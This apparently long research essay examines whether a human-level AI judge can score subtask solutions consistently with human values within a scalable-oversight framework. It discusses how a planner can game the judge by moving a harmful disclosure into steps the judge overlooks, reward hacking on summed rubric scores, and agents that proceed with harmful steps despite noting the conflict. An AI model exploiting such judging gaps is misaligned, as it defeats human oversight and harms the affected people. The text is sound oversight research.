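# Can a human-level AI judge assess partial solutions consistently with human values? The assumption and what would refute it

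## Where the assumption comes from and what depends on it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. Several proposals for solving it split a task that is too hard to check into subtasks that are easier to check, and supervise the system through those. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025), a short position paper from the University of Bonn, sketches a version in which an AI of roughly human ability, instead of a person, scores the answer to each subtask. This version works only if the AI's scores reflect human values consistently across subtasks, which Mai and colleagues assume in a single footnote.

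### Why people cannot simply check the result

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries out behaviour, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. In Go, the rules supply the reward. Most useful work has no such rules, so developers turn to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a sample of outputs, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and the predictions serve as the reward. Developers can also replace the human raters with a language model, usually called a judge, that reads each output and returns a verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural that developers will use one generation of models to judge the next. They also show the standard danger, reward hacking, in which the system in training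 learns to raise its score without doing better work.

Human feedback depends on someone being able to tell good output from bad, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) treats this limit as the root of the oversight problem. Many people who could not write a good novel can still recognise one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. It also lists cases where unaided evaluation fails because the output is extremely technical (machine code), highly complex (a corporate network), or slow to show its effects (a new gene released into an ecosystem).

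Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called such tasks "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy as an example. A system trained on the economic growth measured several years after each policy would learn very slowly, because it would get feedback so rarely. A proxy such as user satisfaction provides faster feedback, but a capable system trained hard on it may learn to manipulate the users.

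### The algorithm

Mai and colleagues' design has three components besides the people. The planner is the more capable AI, which needs supervising. The judge is an AI of roughly human ability. The verifier is a rule-based check that a finished answer is correct. Training uses two collections of tasks, one of ordinary human difficulty and one too hard for people.

1. People give the judge feedback on the human-level tasks, and developers train it until its behaviour accords with their values.
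2. The planner receives a hard task and splits it into subtasks.
3. The judge solves each subtask. Its answer is a partial solution.
4. The judge scores each partial solution for alignment with human values.
5. The planner assembles the partial solutions into a complete solution, which the judge does not score because it is too complex for the judge to assess.
6. The verifier checks whether the complete solution is correct. It does not check values.
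7. Reinforcement learning updates the planner on the verifier's reward plus the sum of the judge's scores.

Developers repeat the first step at regular intervals, so that the judge can follow human values as they change. If $X$ is the hard task, $S$ the complete solution, $V$ the verifier, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the judge's scores on the $n$ partial solutions, then the planner's reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = V(X, S) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i .$$

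Mai and colleagues give no range for the scores and no weighting between the two terms. A plain sum is also flawed because it can grow with the number of subtasks. Still, the formula shows that human values enter the planner's training only through the $r_i$. If these are wrong, nothing in the reward corrects them.

The judge writes the partial solutions, so the planner can raise the second term only by changing how it divides the task and words the pieces. It gains whenever it finds a division whose pieces the judge scores generously, whether or not that division serves anyone's values better.

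*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) also has a model grade its own work piece by piece. Each task has a fixed list of subtasks, and the grades only divide a total reward that the environment has already set, so a generous grade on one subtask takes reward away from another. Mai and colleagues' design has no such limit, because the judge's scores add to the total and the planner chooses the subtasks.

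### The footnote

Mai and colleagues aim their framework at tasks whose partial solutions a human-level AI can judge "reasonably well". In the footnote to that phrase, they assume "that the human-level AI is able to make value-consistent judgements across partial ..." They do not define "value-consistent", give no argument that a human-level AI would have this ability, and report no experiments.

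An example may show why the planner's training needs this assumption. Suppose a system arranging a group dinner tells the restaurant a guest's medical reasons for a diet. The judge marks this down when it happens in a subtask called "collect the guests' preferences" but overlooks it in one called "confirm the booking". Each verdict might look defensible to a person who saw it alone. But a planner trained on the total score will tend to move the disclosure into the booking step, where the judge overlooks it, and the restaurant will still receive the guest's medical information.

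The first step of the algorithm does not obviously prevent this. It trains the judge on human-level tasks one at a time and never compares the judge's verdicts on different pieces of the same task. Consistency would have to be a by-product of alignment on separate tasks. It would also have to carry over to subtasks that the planner invents, which may be very different from the tasks people gave feedback on. Leike and colleagues warned more generally that a learned model of human approval typically gives meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in its training data.

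Several advantages that Mai and colleagues claim for the framework depend on the footnote. They want people to keep control of systems more capable than themselves by updating the judge, whose scores then update the planner. An erratic judge would undermine that control even if people gave perfect feedback. They also expect the framework to resist reward hacking, because a planner would have to satisfy several independent human-aligned constraints at once. "Independent" seems too strong, because all the constraints are judgments by one model, and if that model misses some kind of harm in one part, it may well miss it in the others.

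No one appears to have tested the assumption since. Mai's later slides, *Towards Scalable Alignment of Reasoning Models*, list the next steps as designing a benchmark for the framework and then implementing the method, so neither existed at that point. Mai's group, the mAI alignment lab, lists only the position paper and a talk as outputs on its project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*. The lab's *publications* list, which runs to February 2026, contains no implementation either.

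Related work from other groups does not test the assumption. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) trains one model to split web tasks into subtasks and another to carry them out, but it aims to finish the task, and its scoring does not consider values. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares AI verdicts with human labels on roughly 5,000 individual steps of computer work, but the labels record only whether each step was correct, not whether it was acceptable.

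### What else has to be true

Mai and colleagues need at least four premises besides the assumption in the footnote. It is therefore easy to blame the assumption for failures that come from another premise, or to credit it with successes it did not cause.

- An aligned human-level AI must exist in the first place. The framework takes one as given and then keeps it up to date. An AI could meet this condition on ordinary tasks and still score the parts of a hard task unevenly.
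- The planner must be able to cut hard tasks into subtasks simple enough for the judge to solve and score. Mai and colleagues point to earlier work on competitive programming as evidence that models can learn this. Some tasks may not divide that way at all.
- A verifier must exist for the complete solution. Rules can check a numerical answer or run a program against tests. It is much less clear what rule would check an economic policy, although policy is the sort of task that motivates scalable oversight.
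- The planner must assemble aligned parts into an aligned whole, even though it gets no feedback about the values of the whole. Mai and colleagues call this the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis. It is the premise they discuss most, and they say plainly that it needs empirical study.

In their example of the last point, an AI agent has to find a restaurant that suits every guest and reserve a table. The planner splits the job into three subtasks: ask one guest which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that all the guests like, and book a table at a given restaurant. Each subtask is harmless and does what a person would want. If the agent combines them well, it asks every guest, finds a restaurant they all like, and makes one booking. If it combines them badly, it books a table at every restaurant as soon as a guest mentions it, and only then looks for one they all like. With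 six guests who name three restaurants each, that makes eighteen bookings instead of one.

The judge scores the same three pieces in both programs, so its scores add up to the same total. The verifier may not help, because a rule that checked only whether the group has a table at a restaurant everyone likes would pass both programs. The bad one books that restaurant along with all the others. Under the algorithm as written, the two programs could therefore earn identical rewards. A perfectly consistent judge would not change this, because the fault is in the order of the steps, which the judge never sees.

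*SEAM* (2026), a more recent benchmark, has the same structure with higher stakes. In its computer tasks, the request is legitimate and each screen is harmless on its own, but the screens in combination do harm. AI agents block the harmful step when asked directly about the relevant screens. In the middle of the task, they often go ahead, in many cases after noting the conflict in their own reasoning. The agents can therefore recognise the harm when someone shows them the pieces together, but a judge that scores one piece at a time never gets that combined view.

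One of the remedies Mai and colleagues suggest for bad assembly bears on the footnote. They advise the planner to make each subtask about as demanding as a human-level AI can handle, because very simple subtasks push the difficult logic into the assembly, where no one scores it. That seems right, but it also makes the judge's task harder, since its verdicts have to stay accurate and consistent near the limit of its ability. Their other remedies are to restrict how the planner may combine parts (a ban on nested loops would have prevented the eighteen bookings) and to give the judge a summary of the complete solution. The summary brings back some of the whole-task judging that the framework was built to avoid, and they accept that the resulting evaluation would be imperfect.

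### The same dependence in the proposals of 2018

Mai and colleagues built on three proposals from 2018. Like their own, each needs someone who correctly answers the small questions at the lowest level.

Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, is the direct model for the framework. A person faces a question that is too hard, breaks it into subquestions, gives those to copies of the current AI, and combines the answers. The AI then trains to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it slightly better, and the person repeats the process with the improved copies. To compare two designs for a public transit system, for example, the person might ask about the costs, usefulness and risks of each. Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and Christiano and colleagues hoped the AI would learn these along with everything else.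 So the person, or a model trained to imitate the person to save human time, has to make these judgements sensibly at every level of the breakdown. Mai and colleagues have the planner do both the splitting and the combining. This saves a lot of human work, but it also removes the step where human values entered, and the judge's scores on the parts have to make up for that. The original experiments provide little evidence about any of this, because they used five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program in place of the person.

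Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, divides the evaluation of a task into parts, but not the task itself. To judge a fantasy novel written by an AI, a person would get help from simpler AIs that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. The person would have trained these helpers earlier by giving feedback on their narrower tasks. The method assumes that models can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy", and Leike and colleagues left open whether small errors by the helpers compound at higher levels. Mai and colleagues object that this approach removes people after the first round, but in Leike and colleagues' 2018 paper the user keeps giving feedback at every level while doing a shrinking share of the work.

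*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AIs argue in front of a human judge, each trying to win. If one recommends Bali for a holiday, the other can reply that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange narrows until it reaches a statement the judge can assess correctly, so the judge only has to decide the last point in dispute, not survey the whole question. Irving and colleagues expected trained models to stand in for people in most debates, since human time is expensive. They wrote that whether people are good enough judges at all "is an empirical question". Kenton and colleagues have since trained models by debate with a weaker AI as judge. Their results were encouraging, but the debates were about mathematics, where a reference answer shows who was right.

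Eight years later, Irving returned to the matter as a co-author of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. He and his co-authors observe that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all assume that a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They doubt this for work without crisp criteria, because experts will still disagree about some subtasks. They think splitting a task is still worthwhile if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they call it an open question how far that holds for the research tasks they care about.

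Formal work on oversight mostly sets the difficulty aside. In the usual set-up, as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes it, a single mathematical function encodes people's true preferences and is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. A function always returns the same output for the same input, so part of what Mai and colleagues had to assume about their judge is true of the human standard by definition. Actual people aren't guaranteed to be this consistent, and neither is an AI that learned its values from them.

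## What it means for judgements to be value-consistent

Mai and colleagues don't define "value-consistent", which has at least four reasonable readings. The judge might agree with people about each part (fidelity). It might give the same part the same verdict every time (stability). It might give a value the same weight in every subtask (a common scale). Or its verdicts on the parts might match the verdict people would give the whole (part-whole agreement). A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another, so evidence about the assumption is hard to interpret until someone picks a reading.

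Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, define value consistency as the similarity of a model's answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. They treat this similarity as necessary for having a value at all, but deliberately take no view on which values a model should have. Their definition therefore covers only part of what is needed here, since a judge with steady but repugnant values would meet it. Their comparison of related questions is the closest to Mai and colleagues' "across partial solutions". Moore and colleagues expect less agreement between related questions than between paraphrases, since someone can oppose euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal. Some differences between a judge's verdicts on different subtasks are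 likewise correct.

### Four definitions

Suppose the planner splits a task into subtasks $t_1, \dots, t_n$, with partial solutions $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Let $J(s,t,e)$ be the judge's score for $s$ as an answer to subtask $t$, where $e$ stands for circumstances that should make no difference, such as presentation order, wording and the particular run. Let $h(s,t)$ be the score under the reference standard, meaning the judgements of a stated group of people under stated conditions. A pass mark turns either score into a verdict, accept or reject.

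The judge needs to know the subtask $t$ as well as the partial solution $s$. Telling a restaurant about a guest's allergy may be right when the subtask is to agree on a menu and wrong when it is to confirm a time. The scoring step in Mai and colleagues' pseudocode receives only $s$, probably as a simplification.

**Fidelity** is the probability that the judge's verdict $v_J$ equals the reference verdict $v_h$:

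$$F = \Pr\big[\,v_J(s,t,e) = v_h(s,t)\,\big].$$

The probability depends on which parts go into the test. The relevant parts are those a planner would produce during training, which may differ from the parts in a convenient test set.

**Stability** means that $J(s,t,e) = J(s,t,e')$ whenever only the irrelevant circumstances differ. This definition doesn't use the reference standard, so researchers can measure stability without asking anyone what the right verdict is.

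**A common scale** concerns the weights behind the score. As a simplification, suppose the judge gives each part a baseline score and then adds or subtracts points for each value at stake:

$$J(s,t,e) = b(t) + \sum_k w_k(t)\, x_k(s,t),$$

where $x_k$ measures how well the part respects value $k$ (privacy, say) and $w_k$ is the weight of that value. The judge has a common scale if neither the baseline $b$ nor any weight $w_k$ changes from one subtask to another. The weights could still be the wrong ones. A judge that cares far too much about politeness, but equally so everywhere, has a common scale and poor fidelity.

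**Part-whole agreement** means that combining the verdicts on the parts gives the verdict people would reach on the complete solution if they could assess it. When the algorithm adds scores, the plan with the higher total must be the better plan. When it accepts or rejects parts, all the parts must pass if and only if the whole is acceptable. Part-to-complete generalization is a separate claim about what a planner learns to do when it assembles the parts. The eighteen restaurant bookings violate part-whole agreement regardless of how the planner came to make them.

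A judge whose scores always equalled $h$ would have perfect fidelity and stability, and would use the same scale as people. A judge can satisfy one reading of value-consistency and fail another only if it is imperfect, as every available judge is.

### How a judge can satisfy one reading and fail another

A judge that approves everything is perfectly stable but gives the planner no information. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that should not matter (invariance, or $S$) and how often it changes its verdict after an edit that should matter (sensitivity, or $R$). The judge that approves everything scores $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. The paper proves that every combination of the two scores is possible, so even perfect invariance does not guarantee any minimum sensitivity.

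Chen and colleagues also tested how well seven AI judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits ought to change the verdict. With cut-offs set to keep verdicts steady under at least 90% of the harmless edits, the judges held steady under 94.5% of them but reacted to only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They were also about 12 percentage points better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become more confident. Both are forms of overclaiming, so the judges seem to treat the same fault differently depending on its form. The experiment tested a narrow scientific standard, though, and judges might do better or worse with values such as privacy or fairness.

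Less obviously, a judge can rank the options correctly within every subtask and still pick the wrong plan. In the following made-up example, two plans divide a task into the same two subtasks, and the judge gives the first subtask 2.5 times its proper weight.

| | First subtask | Second subtask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, true score | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Plan B, true score | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Plan A, judge's score | 15 | 3 | 18 |
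| Plan B, judge's score | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The judge correctly prefers A on the first subtask and B on the second, so testing it on which answer is better for each subtask would reveal no errors. But it scores A two points higher overall, even though B is the better plan. A factor smaller than 2.5 can also produce this error. If the judge multiplies the first subtask by $w$, then A wins whenever $6w + 3 > 4w + 6$, or $w > 1.5$. Plans that are closer in true value can change places at smaller distortions. How much the weights of current models shift between settings is an empirical question.

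A judge's scores can agree better with reference scores across all prompts than among responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for responses to 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good responses in general. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. A planner in training similarly has to learn which of several plans for one task is best, and a judge that can only identify which tasks tend to go well would be little help with that.

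### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers most often report fidelity as the percentage of items on which the judge and people agree. This can be very misleading when most parts are acceptable. Cohen's kappa corrects the percentage for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters judged independently, each accepting parts at their usual rate. If people accept a share $a$ of the parts and the judge accepts a share $b$, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

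If people would accept 90 of 100 parts and a judge approves all 100, the two agree on 90 parts, so $p_o = 0.9$. Chance agreement is also $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, so kappa is 0. Despite the 90% agreement, the judge wrongly approves all ten parts that people would reject. Something similar happened with human raters in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), where two people checked whether 100 edits to moral scenarios had changed the intended feature. They agreed on 98% of the edits, but kappa was 0.00 because one of them answered yes every time.

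The gap is also wide for AI judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them and found that "85% agreement" with people on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired responses, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance probably explains only part of this gap, because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

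Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on how common bad parts are. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives two tables with 85% agreement. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where the raters accept about half the items and 0.32 in the one where they accept nearly all. In another table, each rater rejects five of 100 items and they never reject the same one, so agreement is 90% but kappa is −0.05. Shankar and Bangdiwala regard such low values as a defect and recommend the B-statistic instead, which is 0.895 for this table.

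For supervising an AI, that recommendation seems wrong. If one of the raters were the reference standard, the other would be a judge that had rejected five good parts and approved all five bad ones, and a score near zero describes such a judge well. Shankar and Bangdiwala discuss an older remedy that is more useful here, which is to report agreement on acceptances and agreement on rejections separately. For the judge, this means measuring the share of bad parts it approves. That share is worth measuring for each kind of subtask, because a judge with a good overall kappa could still miss every privacy breach that occurs in a booking step.

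### What adding the scores requires

Economists have studied the same problem in asking how to rank policies by adding up different people's well-being. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys what information about the scales different ranking rules require. Suppose each person's well-being is measured on a scale with its own unknown unit and zero. Suppose also that the ranking must prefer any option that is better for everyone, and must not jump when a score changes slightly. Then the only rules that do not depend on the arbitrary units and zeros are dictatorships, which rank options by one person's score alone.

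The theorem is about lists of numbers, so it also applies when each number is the score for a subtask. If the judge scores each subtask on its own unknown scale, no formula can combine the scores fairly. If all the scores share a unit and a zero, adding them works. Adding them also assumes that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts, which no scale can guarantee.

Adding scores requires less than this if the list of subtasks is fixed, because an undeserved bonus on one subtask goes to every plan and cancels out. Only the units then have to match. But Mai and colleagues let the planner choose the subtasks, so the zero point matters too. If the judge gives every subtask one point too many, a plan worth 10 with two subtasks scores 12, while a plan worth 9 with five subtasks scores 14. Developers could instead average the scores, which is one of the rules *VersaPRM* (2025)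 lists for combining scores on reasoning steps. Averaging removes the effect of the extra point but doesn't fix unequal units. In the earlier two-plan example, A would still win by 9 to 8.

There is little reason to expect ordinary training on human preferences to produce a common scale. Mai and colleagues suggest keeping the judge up to date with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method usually trains a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so the training data cannot fix a common zero across prompts.

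A point may also represent different amounts of value in different subtasks. In the Bradley–Terry model, a response that 90% of people prefer always scores about 2.2 points higher than its rival. Suppose that 90% prefer a polite booking message to a curt one, and that 90% prefer a message without a guest's medical details to one that includes them. Both gaps are 2.2 points, although people may think the disclosure is far worse than the rudeness. The gap measures how reliably people prefer one response to the other, not how much the difference matters to them. A language model that writes its score as a number isn't bound by this formula, but nothing in the algorithm trains it to use numbers the same way across subtasks.

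One possible fix is to ask people to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt, and recommends comparisons across prompts because they can improve data quality. They would also give the scales for different prompts at least a common zero. But the questions might be strange, such as whether a search for a restaurant is better than a booking message.

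Comparing responses to the same prompt can help a judge tell them apart, but it doesn't produce scores that the algorithm can sum. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and it often tied responses that differed in quality. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking it directly which response was better cut the share of ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. Each answer is a preference between two responses to one prompt, whereas the sum in Mai and colleagues' reward needs numbers that mean the same thing in different subtasks.

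### What a veto requires

In their discussion, Mai and colleagues write that each component "must pass human-level AI verification". This describes a veto, but under their sum a bad part only costs the planner some points, which good parts elsewhere can earn back. A version with a real veto would pay the verifier's reward only if every part reached the pass mark $\tau$ for its subtask:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = \begin{cases} V(X,S) & \text{if } J(s_i,t_i,e) \ge \tau(t_i) \text{ for every } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

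This requires much less of the judge. If it inflates every score in one subtask by a factor of 2.5, developers can keep every verdict the same by raising that subtask's pass mark by the same factor, but they have to know about the inflation. If they used a pass mark of 2 for every subtask, a part with a true score of 1 would get 2.5 and wrongly pass.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, points out, when discussing its own AI judge, that a judge which is too strict by a constant amount can correlate closely with human graders and still disagree with them about who passes. A high correlation with human scores is therefore not evidence that the pass mark is in the right place.

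A veto cannot rank acceptable plans. With a true pass mark of 2, both plans in the two-plan example pass, and the judge gives the planner no reason to prefer B. Scoring each plan by its weakest part is a compromise. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes this for training on step-by-step reasoning, after training with summed scores led a model to write more "thinking" steps and fewer steps towards a solution. In the two-plan example, this rule picks B even with the judge's inflated scores, but partly by luck, because identifying the weakest part requires comparing levels across subtasks. Blackorby and Bossert's analysis shows that a ranking by the worst-off person stays the same under any stretching of the scale that applies to everyone alike, but can change if each person's scale is stretched separately.

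Some experimental evidence suggests that adding up points, rather than requiring an answer to meet every criterion, has large effects. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes two small language models trained to give medical advice using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria and added up the points. The smaller model's score on such lists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. The model had earned points for easy advice while omitting or burying the important advice.

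When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, they recovered about a third of the loss. Before any training, naming a specific item without analysing it raised the summed score by 7.3 points and slightly lowered the grouped one. Their full method, which also gives each group a condition that voids it, reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model. Vetoes therefore helped but did not solve the problem, though the method still summed scores across groups. The criteria were properties of a single answer rather than solutions to separate subtasks, and an AI judge applied the physicians' criteria. Even so, this looks like a failure of part-whole agreement that a more faithful judge of the individual criteria would not have prevented.

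### A weak and a strong version of the assumption

The difference between vetoing and adding suggests two versions of what Mai and colleagues assume.

The weak version is about verdicts. For every kind of subtask that the planner can produce, the judge rarely approves a part that the reference standard would reject, and rarely rejects one that it would accept:

$$\Pr[v_J = \text{accept} \mid v_h = \text{reject},\, t] \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr[v_J = \text{reject} \mid v_h = \text{accept},\, t] \le \delta,$$

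for small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and regardless of how the planner words the subtask. The limits apply to each kind of subtask separately, because a low average error could hide one kind where the judge is lax.

The strong version is about scores. Apart from small errors, the judge's score is the reference score multiplied by a positive constant that is the same for every subtask:

$$J(s,t,e) = a\,h(s,t) + \text{error},$$

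where the errors average out to zero within each kind of subtask and each style of wording. This combines fidelity with a common scale. It implies correct verdicts on all parts except those close to the pass mark, so it gives most of what the weak version asks for. The converse fails, since a judge can put the pass mark in the right place everywhere and use a different unit in every subtask.

Both versions require only some kinds of stability. Random variation between runs slows training on summed scores but does not favour any particular plan. Variation caused by changes in wording is more serious, because the planner can learn to exploit it. Neither version requires part-whole agreement, because that depends on the task and how the parts fit together as well as on the judge.

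The algorithm as written needs the strong version. The looser statement that every component must pass needs the weak one, and the framework could rely on that alone if a veto replaced the sum. Bowkis and colleagues set a weaker condition than either version for splitting a task to be worthwhile. Meeting it would be a reason to prefer this kind of oversight to judging the whole directly, but not a reason to trust the result. One of their examples is a problem for both versions, that of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming (hiding its real aims from its overseers). If experts disagree about the answer, $h$ has no single value for the judge to match.

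## What a human-level judge is, and how AI judges compare with people on single steps

Both versions of the assumption require low error rates, and calling the judge "human-level" suggests that it would make mistakes about as often as a person does. But "human-level" could refer to general ability, to assessing work, or to recognising what people value, and the framework depends most on the last. In most published tests, AI judges decide whether single steps of a task are correct. The best judges come close to trained people on some of these questions, such as whether a subgoal is complete, but do much worse at noticing that a subgoal is infeasible or that an agent has caused side effects.

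### Three meanings of "human-level"

General ability is an average over many kinds of task, so an AI and a person can have the same average but differ widely on particular tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of one set of questions, but people beat all the base models on another set. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, whether a model counts as "human-level at spatial reasoning" would depend on the test.

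Skill at assessing work seems to grow with general ability, at least when the work is either right or wrong. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared AI judges on several established benchmarks. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests whether a judge can tell a correct response from an incorrect one, accuracy rose from 70.1% for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 to 94.7% for the larger Claude Opus 5.5, which also reasoned before answering.

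Recognising what people value did not improve in the same way. Subramanian also had the judges score 300 responses that people had rated for helpfulness. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.44 for Haiku and 0.43 for Opus. Noise in the ratings may limit any judge's score, but it is probably not the whole explanation, since six cheaper models that return a probability without writing any text reached 0.45 to 0.50. The margins of error overlap, so this is only suggestive. Helpfulness is different from privacy or fairness, but it is at least a human preference rather than a fact that a judge can work out by reasoning.

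The difference makes sense because a strong reasoner can check a calculation without knowing anything about people, but it has to have learned what people object to before it can tell that a dinner guest would mind the restaurant knowing about an illness. The judge also has to apply that knowledge when it gives a verdict, and it may not, since agents in the SEAM benchmark often noted a conflict while reasoning and went ahead anyway.

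The term "human-level" also doesn't specify which humans the judge should match. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, reports no human pass rate because the rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had, and whether someone reviewed their work first. There is no standard choice for any of these. An ordinary reader might approve a courteous message that grants the correct refund, while a supervisor would notice that nobody checked whether the customer was entitled to one. On such questions, the expert's standard is higher and better. It is less clear that experts should set the standard on values. A doctor knows more than a patient about what a treatment will do, but not about which risks the patient ought to accept. So a judge could be much better than the average person on one part of a task and worse than the relevant expert on another,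 while a third part has no obvious expert to compare it with.

### Typical and dependable performance

Most comparisons with people report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how often models are right every time. Its 544 prompts are easy for people. One is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related questions, and the researchers gave each prompt to 18 models repeatedly.

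The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they scored 100%, so they were able to do every task. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict score was 80 percentage points.

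These figures probably overstate the problem for a judge that reads text, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving pictures. Kelly and colleagues also selected their initial prompts for difficulty, keeping a prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. A random sample of easy questions would produce higher scores. Still, this selection partly reflects the judge's situation, because a planner that gains from generous scores has a reason to find questions the judge gets wrong.

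Two kinds of weakness can produce the same accuracy figure. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) rewords each question several times and calls a model's ability reliable if it is always right, brittle if it is sometimes right, and absent if it is never right. A judge could reach 90% accuracy by being brittle on many questions, or by being reliable on nine tenths of them and never right on the rest. The planner could exploit the first judge by finding favourable wording, and the second by moving the harm to where that judge never sees it. Choosing the judge with the best average score does not necessarily give the most reliable one. *SO-Arena* (2026) found that, among 18 models built to return quick verdicts, the two most reliable ranked only sixth and eighth in performance.

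### Step-by-step grading began in mathematics

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the result. Mai and colleagues' judge resembles a process reward model, but it grades answers to subtasks instead of lines of an argument, and it grades them for alignment with human values.

Researchers developed step-level grading on mathematics problems. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) summarises the early results. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that models could reach similar error rates on final answers with or without feedback on their steps, but needed that feedback to get the reasoning right. Lightman and colleagues then found that feedback on steps produces better graders than feedback on final answers. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains labels for about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions, according to *AgentProcessBench* (Fan,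 Ye and colleagues, 2026). Later benchmarks tested the graders. In ProcessBench they must find the earliest mistake in each of 3,400 solutions, and PRMBench covers different types of error in 83,000 steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) stresses that telling right final answers from wrong ones and finding faulty steps are different abilities, so a good result on one cannot replace a test of the other.

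Mathematics is a favourable case for this kind of grading because a step usually either follows or doesn't, and a solver can go back and fix a mistake. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent often can't undo sending a wrong email or deleting an essential file.

### Step-by-step verdicts on AI agents

Fan and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from the work of AI agents that use tools such as web search and a command line. They took 200 tasks from four existing benchmarks, which cover web research, calls to software tools, customer-service conversations, and questions that require combining several facts. Five models each attempted every task, producing 1,000 runs with a total of 8,509 steps.

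Human experts marked each step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference (for example, opening a web page that turned out to be missing), and −1 if it was wrong or counterproductive. Once an agent made a mistake, they also marked every later step that depended on it −1, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

Two experts labelled each run independently. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. They could see labels suggested by three AI models, which might have influenced them. To check this, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the suggestions. The new group's labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of the steps.

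The researchers then asked 20 models to label the same steps. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on, matched the human labels on 81.6% of them, so on average it was not far from the level of trained people. Its score was 7.5 points below the agreement between the two experts but only about 2.5 points below the agreement of the separate group. The second comparison is arguably fairer, because the separate group, like the model, had to reproduce the final labels without seeing the suggestions.

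Most of the other judges were much worse. The best open model, a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, matched 68.5% of the labels. A judge that marked every step +1 would have scored roughly 63%, based on the share of correct steps in each part of the benchmark. Eight of the 20 models scored below that.

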